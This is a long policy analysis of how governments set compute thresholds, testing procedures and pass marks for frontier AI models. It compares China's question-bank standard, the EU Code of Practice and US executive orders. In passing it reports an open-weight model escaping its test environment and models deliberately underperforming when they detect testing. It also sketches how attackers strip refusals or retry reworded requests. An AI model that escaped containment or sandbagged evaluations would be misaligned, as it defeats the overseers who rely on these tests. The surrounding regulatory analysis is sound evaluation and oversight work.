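Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, 2.8 × 10^24 in two years and 4.6 × 10^23 in three. It would also fall below the EU threshold after about fifteen months.

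The answer depends heavily on the rate. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate, a doubling every 16 months, which OpenAI researchers found in 2020 for programs that classify images. At that rate, 10^26 would fall only to 2.1 × 10^25 in three years, about 45 times higher than the figure from Ho and colleagues. The faster estimate is more relevant because it comes from recent general-purpose models, but it is an average over many abilities, and the rate for hacking or virology could differ. The Reason Foundation concludes that even at the slow rate, a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models while still catching older, less efficient ones.

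Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Outside estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the initial training. A reply there points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26, because the statement covers only "most" models.

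In California, a company that has trained one model above 10^26 is a frontier developer, so Anthropic probably remains one. But according to the National Law Review, the law requires a transparency report at the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model, and most of this year's Claude models apparently don't meet the definition of a frontier model. Anthropic may publish such reports anyway, as it did before the law existed. Most of the same models probably exceed the EU's lower threshold, though this is uncertain for the smaller ones because Kaplan said many used "considerably less" than 10^26.

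Total spending on computing keeps growing, which pushes more models over any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10^26. Such forecasts start from outside estimates of past training runs, so the true numbers could be lower if Kaplan is right about those estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that makes similar projections, concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

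So one trend is a reason to raise the line and the other is a reason to lower it, and the right choice depends on the line's purpose. If a government wants to examine the handful of most advanced models, because nobody yet knows what they can do, it should raise the line as the frontier advances. If it wants to cover every model that can take over a hospital network, it should lower the line as that ability takes less compute to achieve. But a line at 4.6 × 10^23 operations would cover a model with 13 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, which plenty of small companies can train. A government might reasonably exempt such models if defenders have had three years to repair the flaws that the first dangerous model exploited. An exemption would be harder to justify for models that can help with biological weapons, because weaknesses in the human body can't be patched like flaws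 in software.

Kumar and Manning also consider a relative threshold, which covers any model whose training run is within a factor of ten of the largest so far. This would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Applying it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers usually keep secret.

Another option is to measure the result of initial training instead of the compute it used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set common limits based partly on "loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text. A more efficient training method lowers a model's loss without using more compute, so a threshold based on loss would at least reflect the improvement. But as Kaplan points out, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore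 differ greatly in their ability to hack.

If no threshold lasts, the procedure for changing it matters more than the threshold itself. Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. To calm fears of surprise or overreach, they suggest scheduled reviews by a competent agency and a clause limiting how far any update can extend the law. The EU Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only make recommendations to the legislature. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier version of the bill that would have let the attorney general adjust part of the definitions by regulation.

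The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These factors don't include how well the threshold separates dangerous models from others, though the department could consider that under a general instruction to serve the law's purposes. State officials may be losing interest in a single threshold. The review announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI developers.

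### A threshold that outsiders cannot see

The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 avoids the ageing problem. If the NSA measures hacking ability directly, it doesn't matter whether a developer used 10^26 operations or 10^24 to achieve it. The agency can also adjust its tests without asking Congress.

This leaves developers uncertain. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, said in August that nobody really understands "what will put their model in the penalty box" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). A company may ask the government about a model still under development, which helps, but by then it has probably spent much of the model's budget. It also has to identify itself and its model to get an answer.

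Companies have little reason to rig the benchmark while participation is voluntary, because one that dislikes the review can stay away. This weakens the usual argument for keeping a benchmark secret, which is that developers can't train against it. Since a high score brings a model under review, the worry is mostly that a company would teach its model to fail the published tasks while keeping its skill at similar ones. Secrecy would be more useful if a high score led to something the company could not refuse, such as export controls. It might also keep adversaries from learning which attacks worry the government most.

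*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a compromise borrowed from export control. For decades, the US government has published technical parameters for sensitive goods, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Manufacturers can use these parameters to check whether the rules cover their products. For AI, the government could publish a compute or capability threshold and run classified tests on the models that cross it.

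Suppose the public screen is 10^25 operations. The company behind Heron, at 3 × 10^26, knows from the planning stage that the government will want to test its model. So does the rival at 8 × 10^25, whose model fell below the ministry's threshold. The classified tests then decide which of the two is covered, and neither company sees the questions. Because the tests make the finer distinctions, the screen can be low and rather crude. Weil and colleagues recommend much the same approach, using compute as the initial filter and capability tests to complement it.

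A lower compute threshold means more testing. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is roughly right, a threshold of 10^25 operations would send the NSA well over a hundred models by the end of 2028. Companies can also design around a published threshold. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of powerful chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and the department rewrote the rule a year later. De Mooy expects developers to get around compute thresholds in similar ways and would add checks on major changes after training, how a developer releases the model, and incidents after release.

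The US government briefly had half of this scheme, a public threshold without classified tests. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025. According to the Harvard Law Review, this also ended the plan to add model weights to the export-control list.

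### Open-weight and foreign models

Executive Order 14409 does not distinguish between open and closed models. The exemption for models with public weights comes from the unpublished framework, and it may not last. According to Mitchell's sources, officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rescinded export rule also exempted these models. In the EU, developers of open models are exempt from some paperwork unless their model has systemic-risk status.

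Exempting open models from a pre-release review is odd, because nobody can recall published weights. The government has to find any problem before publication to act in time. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that reviews should cover open models. It cites Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which researchers reported had escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems.

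The main argument for the exemption is competition. Without it, American developers of open models, such as Nvidia, would face a delay that their Chinese rivals would not. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", adding, "China doesn't care about that." If equally capable Chinese weights are free to download, holding back an American model for 30 days protects hospitals very little. The delay could still give the government advance notice of what attackers will soon have, which is a reason to review open models even without the power to block their release. Weil and colleagues would keep an exemption but let regulators narrow it if open models start to add materially to a specific risk.

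Governments have more leverage over foreign developers that want customers in their countries. The EU Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and generally requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the Union. South Korea has a similar requirement for large foreign AI companies, which its decree defines by revenue and user numbers, with one threshold set at one million daily Korean users. Neither rule has much effect on an anonymous group that posts weights online and sells nothing. One expert told Axios that, for American officials, restricting the use of Chinese models is a separate dispute about access and government purchasing.

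### Models altered after review

Soon after a covered model is reviewed, its developer may train it further or connect it to new tools, and if the weights are public, other people may remove its safeguards. Executive Order 14409 has no clause about such changes. If Heron became much better at hacking after another month of reinforcement learning, the company would decide whether to go back to the government.

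SB 53 does count later training toward a model's total, but its definitions leave a gap. Suppose the company publishes Heron's weights and a two-person firm uses 10^22 operations to train it to stop refusing requests. The altered Heron is a frontier model because its total includes the original 3 × 10^26 operations. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, and the firm has used a ten-thousandth of that. On a plain reading, no frontier developer is answerable for the change.

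The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 have a similar gap. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Removing a model's refusals is the most worrying modification, but it takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so it is among the least likely to trigger these duties.

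Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, raises a related problem because the smaller model can inherit much of the larger one's ability at far lower cost. New York's legislature tried to address this in a bill it passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. Weil and colleagues suggest that one set of paperwork can serve a whole family of similar models, but that rules against a specific danger may have to cover the distilled versions too.

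De Mooy's broadest objection is to deciding coverage model by model. Companies increasingly combine models into systems of agents that share memory, use tools and assign one another tasks. A company could run twenty copies of a model that falls just below every threshold in the table and give them software for scanning networks. Together, the copies might manage an attack that no single copy could, even though the model's training compute would be unchanged.

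## Specifying the tests

Directives differ greatly in how much they specify about the tests for covered models. China's rules for public chatbots specify how many questions to ask, how many bad answers to allow and how often to change the questions. The EU's AI Act calls for testing that reflects the "state of the art" and leaves almost every number to the developer. The US government has published advice on running tests, but the one test that Executive Order 14409 requires is classified.

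### China's question banks

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued interim rules for generative AI services. A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the service with the authorities. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) supplies the standard for that assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued this technical document in early 2024. When filing a service, the provider assesses it against these requirements, or hires an agency to do so, and submits the report.

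A successor national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 with much the same figures. Its English translation is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The Administration classes the standard as recommended, but the standard's stated uses include filing, so a company that wants to file a service has good reason to follow it.

Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including pornography, harmful falsehoods and inciting subversion. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice.

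For each test, the provider writes a bank of questions and draws a random sample from it. The table gives the minimum figures in the 2025 standard.

| What the assessor checks | Size of bank | Sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions, judged by people | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to risky questions, judged by software | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
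| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, judged by people | None | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | None | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The provider must update the question banks at least once a month. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting forbidden content, which it must update every week.

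The two refusal tests check for opposite faults, refusing too little and refusing too much. A chatbot that refused every question would never produce forbidden content, so it would get full marks on the first three tests in the table, but it would fail the fourth. The questions in that test cover topics that a nervous developer would be tempted to block altogether: China's political system, ethnic groups, history, "heroic martyrs", gender, age and health.

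The Chinese standard requires testers to judge the model's original output, before any further processing, so a company can't pass by relying on a filter to block bad output. The test therefore measures what the public would get if the filters failed, whereas the ministry in the earlier example tested Heron with its filters on, as the public will use it.

### One service goes through the procedure

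Suppose a company in Hangzhou has built Lantern, a general-purpose chatbot that handles text in Chinese and English. Its staff start with the main question bank, which needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 850 + 280 = 1,130 questions. The bank needs 2,000, so the company can spread the remaining 870 over the risks as it likes. The staff also write instructions for recognising each risk in an answer.

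They draw 1,000 questions, put them to Lantern and read the answers. They find a risk in 62, so 93.8% are acceptable. Software judges the answers to a second draw and finds 91.5% acceptable. Lantern then refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, six more than the required minimum. But it also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, which is over the limit of 15. Most of those 24 are about ethnic minorities and modern history.

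The company trains Lantern to refuse less often and reruns all the tests, because training that improves one result can worsen another. Lantern now refuses only 11 of the questions it should answer. It also refuses fewer of the questions it should refuse, but the new total of 286 is still one above the minimum. The two content scores fall slightly but stay above 90%.

Much of the remaining work is checking paperwork. The assessor samples the company's records of where its training data came from, checks that the people who labelled data had safety training, and tests the complaints channel. The standard suggests that users need no more than four clicks to stop the company from training on what they type.

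Unlike the 2025 standard, the 2024 document explains how to write up the results. The report marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". If the company did the work itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part of the assessment must sign. One person can sign in two roles. A single failed provision reduces the overall conclusion to "partially met", and the company must explain the failure. It can describe another measure that achieves the same effect, or a plan for meeting the requirement later. The document does not explain what the authorities should do with a report that concludes "partially met".

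After launch, the company has to assess Lantern again whenever it makes an "important" update. Neither document defines the word.

### How firm the Chinese figures are

These rules are less rigid than they look. The 2024 document says providers "should" meet the question bank sizes and make the monthly updates, but failing to follow a recommendation does not affect the overall conclusion. The sample sizes and pass marks are binding. The 2025 standard requires the 90% pass mark in its main text, but gives the question banks, samples and refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that the model refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. A company that ignored the appendix would have to persuade the authorities that some other test showed the same thing.

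In 2024, a provider had to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, the provider chooses and announces the number of times itself.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated both documents, doubts that companies racing to release new models will pay full attention to China's standards. It also thinks the standards reflect the leadership's worry about content the Communist Party finds objectionable, and the list of risks supports this view. Neither hacking nor weapons has its own category, so questions about them would have to go under a heading such as "other content prohibited by laws". The 2024 document did urge providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. But it included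 no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the advice. An American official worried about cyberattacks would therefore learn little from Lantern's results.

### What the EU's Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't specify a number of questions, a score or a particular tool.

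Article 55 gives a company three ways to show that it has complied. The strongest is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that does so is presumed to meet the obligations the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, a company may rely on a code of practice. A company that uses neither must convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

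The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the only one of these documents available for general-purpose models. Independent experts led the drafting, and signing is voluntary. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, and its chairs assumed that it would affect only about 5 to 15 companies. Following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance but is not "conclusive evidence" of it.

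### From risk to decision under the Code

Suppose the company behind Heron has signed the Code and wants to sell Heron in Europe. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the company to complete a full assessment before Heron goes on the market.

The developer first identifies risks. Four are mandatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It then looks for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang with some technical skill using Heron to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom.

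The analysis starts with information that isn't about Heron itself, such as records of past attacks on hospitals and interviews with security staff. The company uses this information to design its evaluations. The Code lists methods to choose from, including question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended, because a fixed list of tasks can't reveal a behaviour that nobody thought of.

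The company combines the results with its scenarios to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Under the Code, the estimate can be anything from a label such as "moderate" to a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros.

The company must judge the estimate against criteria it has already written into its safety framework. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one that the model hasn't reached. The capability threshold from the earlier example, taking over all twenty computers without human help, could serve as a cyber tier. The company must also allow a safety margin in case its tests underestimated Heron or its safeguards fail. If it finds any risk unacceptable, it must hold Heron back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

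The company must normally give the EU's AI Office a report by the time Heron goes on sale. The report explains each evaluation, how the company scored it and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of people. It includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and officials can ask for more. These examples make it harder for a company to make a weak test sound impressive.

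A company can skip some of the work, including the search for outside evaluators, if a new model is similar to one it has already assessed. A model counts as similar if it scores no higher than the earlier one on suitable benchmarks, apart from minor gains, and the company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

### How the Code describes a good test

The Code requires evaluations to have three qualities. "Internal validity" means that the result is accurate for the test as the company ran it, which calls for large enough samples, repeated runs and test questions that are kept out of the training data. "External validity" means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. "Reproducibility" means that someone else with the same materials would get a consistent result.

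The most demanding part concerns elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. They might write better prompts, give the model software tools, let it work for longer or train it further. The Code requires a company's elicitation to match the efforts of the attackers in its scenarios and the way it expects customers to use the model. The company must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it detects that it is being tested.

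Elicitation can change a score a great deal. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the practices of eight developers with this part of the Code. The reported techniques include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in hacking tests, and five attempts at a weapons-related task. If a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Both figures are correct, but the higher one better reflects the danger when an attacker can easily tell success from failure, as a hacker usually can, because that attacker will keep trying.

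The Code doesn't specify how many attempts to allow, a minimum size for a question bank, or a pass mark. The drafters left such figures out on purpose. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they dropped KPIs (key performance indicators, or numerical targets) and strengthened the reporting duties instead.

One of the few figures left in the Code is a suggested minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations, including time to design them and analyse the results. Even a full 30-day review under Executive Order 14409, about 21 business days, would only just meet it.

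### The missing European standards

Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols", but Europe has no harmonised standard for testing general-purpose models. The Commission can request one under Article 40 (*Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), but it has put this off to see how the Code works first, according to an MLex article on the EU's wait-and-see approach.

The standards being drafted are for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act that includes, for example, software for sorting job applications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for them, such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. In October 2025 the two main standards bodies adopted measures to speed up the delayed work, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. These included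 having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The bodies aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026. One of the standards, on quality management, passed on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

After a standard is adopted, the Commission reviews it, and companies that follow it gain a presumption of compliance only once its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal. If standards for general-purpose models take as long, companies will rely on the Code for years.

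### American guidance without an American test

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closer than its successor to prescribing a public test. It asked NIST for red-teaming guidelines and required developers to report how their models performed in tests based on them. Until the guidelines existed, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as biological weapons and software vulnerabilities. On a literal reading, a developer that had run no such tests had no results to report.

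NIST had only reached the second draft of its guidance on misuse when President Trump revoked the order. According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the public could comment on that draft until 15 March 2025, almost two months after the revocation.

Since then, NIST and CAISI have concentrated on how to measure well. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft guide for tests that software can run and score. The guide covers choosing a benchmark to suit the question, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI describes consistent practice in the field as "only beginning to emerge". It also says automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, though they are useful to an organisation short of time, expertise or money.

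In another publication, NIST evaluated 22 leading language models on three popular benchmarks and analysed the results with a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is. A plain percentage score describes how a language model did on the questions in the benchmark, while NIST's method estimates how it would do on questions of that kind in general, and how uncertain that estimate is. A regulator usually wants the broader estimate, because attackers ask questions that aren't in the benchmarks.

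Other governments have produced similar advice with similar limits. In July 2026 an international network of government testing bodies, NAAIMES (2026), published best practices for evaluations. The document does not cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, or red-teaming. It also leaves out tests of AI agents, which raise extra problems such as designing a sealed environment for the agent to work in. Leaving these topics out is sensible in a first guide, but they include much of what an office reviewing a model like Heron would need to know.

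None of this guidance is a test that a model must take before release. Executive Order 14409 doesn't specify the tasks in the NSA's classified benchmarking process, the tools a model may use, the number of attempts or whether the model's safeguards are on. It also doesn't require the NSA to follow NIST's advice on measurement. Outsiders cannot repeat the process or compare its results with their own, though it may well be excellent.

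### Exact and open-ended requirements compared

The Chinese figures are easy to check. An inspector with Lantern's records can count the questions, confirm that the company drew them at random and read a few dozen answers. The company can also budget for the work, because it knows it must write about 3,000 questions and judge answers to most of them. The EU asks for much more expertise. The Code suggests that evaluators have a doctorate, three years' relevant experience or something equivalent, and the officials who read their reports need to understand the field nearly as well.

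A company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Suppose Lantern had scored only 82% at first. The company could have trained it on all 2,000 questions in the bank, then drawn another 1,000 of them for a new test. Lantern might then have scored 97%, but still only 84% on unfamiliar questions. The 2025 standard's suggested safety measures include using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is sound engineering, but the standard doesn't require the company to keep separate questions for the assessment. The EU Code, by contrast, lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show that a result is valid.

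Monthly updates ought to help, but the Chinese standard doesn't state how many questions must change, so a company could replace one a month and technically comply. Each provider also writes its own question bank, and the standard sets the number and topics of the questions but not their difficulty. If Lantern scores 93% and a competitor scores 91% on harder questions, the competitor may have the safer model.

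Detailed rules also become outdated. The 31 risks hardly changed between the 2024 and 2025 documents, and nearly all of them concern what a chatbot might produce in reply to a user. An AI agent can cause a different kind of harm, such as breaking into a computer while doing a harmless task, and asking it 1,000 questions is a poor way to find out whether it would.

In principle, the "state of the art" requirement changes as testing methods improve, without anyone amending the Code. If researchers find a better way to elicit models' hacking skills, a company that has signed the Code should start using it. The Code also requires a company to update its report on a model already on sale if testing methods improve enough to undermine the report's conclusions.

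Somebody has to decide what the state of the art is. The Code defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond "best practice", and defines best practice as what the providers of these models accept as best. If only a dozen or so companies are involved, they have a lot of influence over what counts as best practice. Because the state of the art goes beyond best practice, a regulator can point to a better method from a university or a government institute, but the company can reply that the method is unproven or doesn't suit its model.

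Suppose Heron's developer gives it ten attempts at the mock hospital network with ordinary tools, and Heron fails every time. An official objects that serious testers would have trained away Heron's refusals and built special software to guide it. The company answers that no criminal gang in its scenarios could do that. Both arguments are reasonable readings of the Code, which has no figure that would settle the matter. The AI Office would have to decide, using enforcement powers it has had since August 2026. Until then, the company can't be sure whether it has complied, and a cautious competitor may spend ten times as much on the same requirement.

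Even voluntary guidance from bodies such as CAISI and NAAIMES could narrow such disputes. Once most developers follow a published method, a developer that ignores it will find it hard to argue that its approach reflects the state of the art.

A government can also make the procedure public and keep the questions secret. NIST began to do this in July 2026 with a voluntary programme called AI Technology Evaluation. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme supplies common data, metrics and scoring, but that the data is "blind" and not meant for training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that models have no access to the test data in advance, which should make the results more rigorous than those of public benchmarks. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet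 test for the dangers that most worry governments. The same design would work for hacking, provided the government kept writing new tasks, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers may be able to reconstruct the tasks from its logs.

How exact a test can be also depends on the danger. Forbidden content is fairly easy to recognise in a single answer, so a large sample of questions gives a fair estimate of how often a model produces it. Hacking ability depends on the tools, time and persistence of the person using the model, and a test precise enough for any inspector to check would probably miss what the most capable attackers could do. A directive can still set the requirements that won't quickly go out of date. It could require testers to test both the version the company plans to sell and one without safeguards, allow at least a stated number of attempts and working days,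 and keep every record. It could leave the choice of tasks to people who follow the field.

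## Setting pass marks and sample sizes

Someone has to decide which test scores are good enough. In China, a standards committee set the pass mark for all providers at 90% of answers free of the 31 listed risks. California, New York and the EU leave the equivalent decision about frontier models to the developers. A score only estimates how a system behaves in general, so if the test is small, a bad system can pass or a good one can fail by chance.

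### Passing by luck

Suppose Lantern, the Hangzhou chatbot, would give acceptable answers to 89% of all possible risky questions. It should fail, because the pass mark is 90%. But the assessor sees its answers to only a sample of 1,000 questions, and Lantern passes if at least 900 of those answers are acceptable.

A sample will contain, on average, 1,000 × 0.89 = 890 acceptable answers. The standard deviation, which measures how far samples typically stray from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 9.9. The pass mark is therefore about one standard deviation above Lantern's average. On a bell curve, that gives Lantern about a one-in-six chance of passing. By the same method, a chatbot with a true rate of 91%, which should pass, has about a one-in-eight chance of failing.

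This calculation assumes that the assessor draws the questions at random from a very large pool, that one answer doesn't affect another, and that the judges make no mistakes. The Chinese procedure has two such tests, one judged by people and one by software, and a service has to pass both. If the two draws were independent, an 89% system would pass both only about one time in 35. Retakes would make passing easier. On a single test, a company that could draw a fresh sample after every failure would have roughly even odds of passing by its fourth try, without improving the system.

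With a larger sample of 10,000 questions, the chance that an 89% system passes a single test falls below one in a thousand. But no sample size helps with users who pick their questions deliberately. If Lantern answers badly when questions are written as poems, and the question bank contains hardly any poems, its score is a fair guide to how it answers ordinary users but not users who have noticed the weakness.

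### What a clean record proves

When a failure could be very serious, testers hope to see none. Suppose the ministry sends Heron 1,000 requests for help with attacking hospitals. Even if Heron refuses every one, its true failure rate could still be above zero.

If Heron's true failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^1,000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.003, or 0.3%. At any higher rate, a test of this size would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The strongest claim the ministry can make with 95% confidence is therefore that the rate is below about 0.3%.

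Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000, the ministry needs 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total. The stricter bound matters for a popular service. Out of a million harmful requests, a system that fails 0.3% of the time would help with 3,000, and one that fails once in 10,000 would help with 100.

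The bound holds only if the trials are independent. A tester might write 20 requests and word each one 50 ways. If Heron responds the same way to every version of a request, the 1,000 trials contain only 20 separate observations, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. By testing thirty thousand blunt requests, the ministry would have got a very precise figure for blunt requests, but not for the disguised ones that got past Heron earlier.

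### Attackers who keep trying

A safeguard that fails 1% of the time will probably let through an attacker who can try 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the safeguard stops all of them is 0.99^100 ≈ 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. With 300 attempts, that chance rises to 95%.

This assumes that every attempt has the same 1% chance of succeeding, regardless of earlier attempts. In real systems, the chance can be lower or higher. Some filters consistently block a given request, so repeating it is useless. But a persistent attacker will change the wording and learn from each refusal, which can make later attempts much more likely to succeed. After one success, the attacker can post the wording online, where it will work nearly 100% of the time for anyone who copies it, until the developer notices.

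Developers can adapt too, for example by closing an account after ten blocked requests. An attacker with one account then has less than a 10% chance of getting through, but this only helps if opening another account is difficult. So a release criterion based on a failure rate per request should state how many attempts the attacker gets.

### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines the catastrophe (broadly, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident) but does not set a test score. Each developer must comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may revise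 its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This release criterion had no pass mark, so a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Later amendments dropped the criterion and adopted California's approach of holding developers to their published frameworks.

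The EU Code of Practice requires measurable risk tiers, but each company chooses where its tiers begin. Heron's developer might start its top cyber tier at the ability to take control of 20 computers without human help, while a competitor might choose 200.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, explains that the company uses one document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for both California's law and the EU Code. The framework shares two biological and chemical thresholds with the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new kinds of weapon.

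Neither definition contains a number. An attorney general could fairly easily show that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but would find it much harder to prove that a model functionally substitutes for a world-leading specialist if the developer, which wrote that phrase, interprets it differently.

### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic had to apply the CB-2 definition again in November 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new model in the usual two versions, the public Fable and the less restricted Mythos. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

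Much of the evidence came from exercises in which teams used the model to work on a difficult scientific problem. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

- No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.
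- In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the other scenario, 14 of 16 thought so.
- The model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing barely relevant research and exaggerating how new an idea was.

Two of these results suggest that the model helps a lot, and the other two suggest that its help isn't enough to produce a workable plan. Anthropic gave more weight to the shortcomings, which is defensible under the wording of CB-2 because saving a team three weeks is different from replacing the specialist it lacks. But the published evidence doesn't show how such results translate into a verdict, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 30 working days, or a feasibility score of 6, would have changed it.

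Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and describes such assessments as a matter of "vibes". He worries more about a step change. Each new model does modestly better than the last, and each time the company reasonably concludes that the small improvement hasn't crossed the line. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

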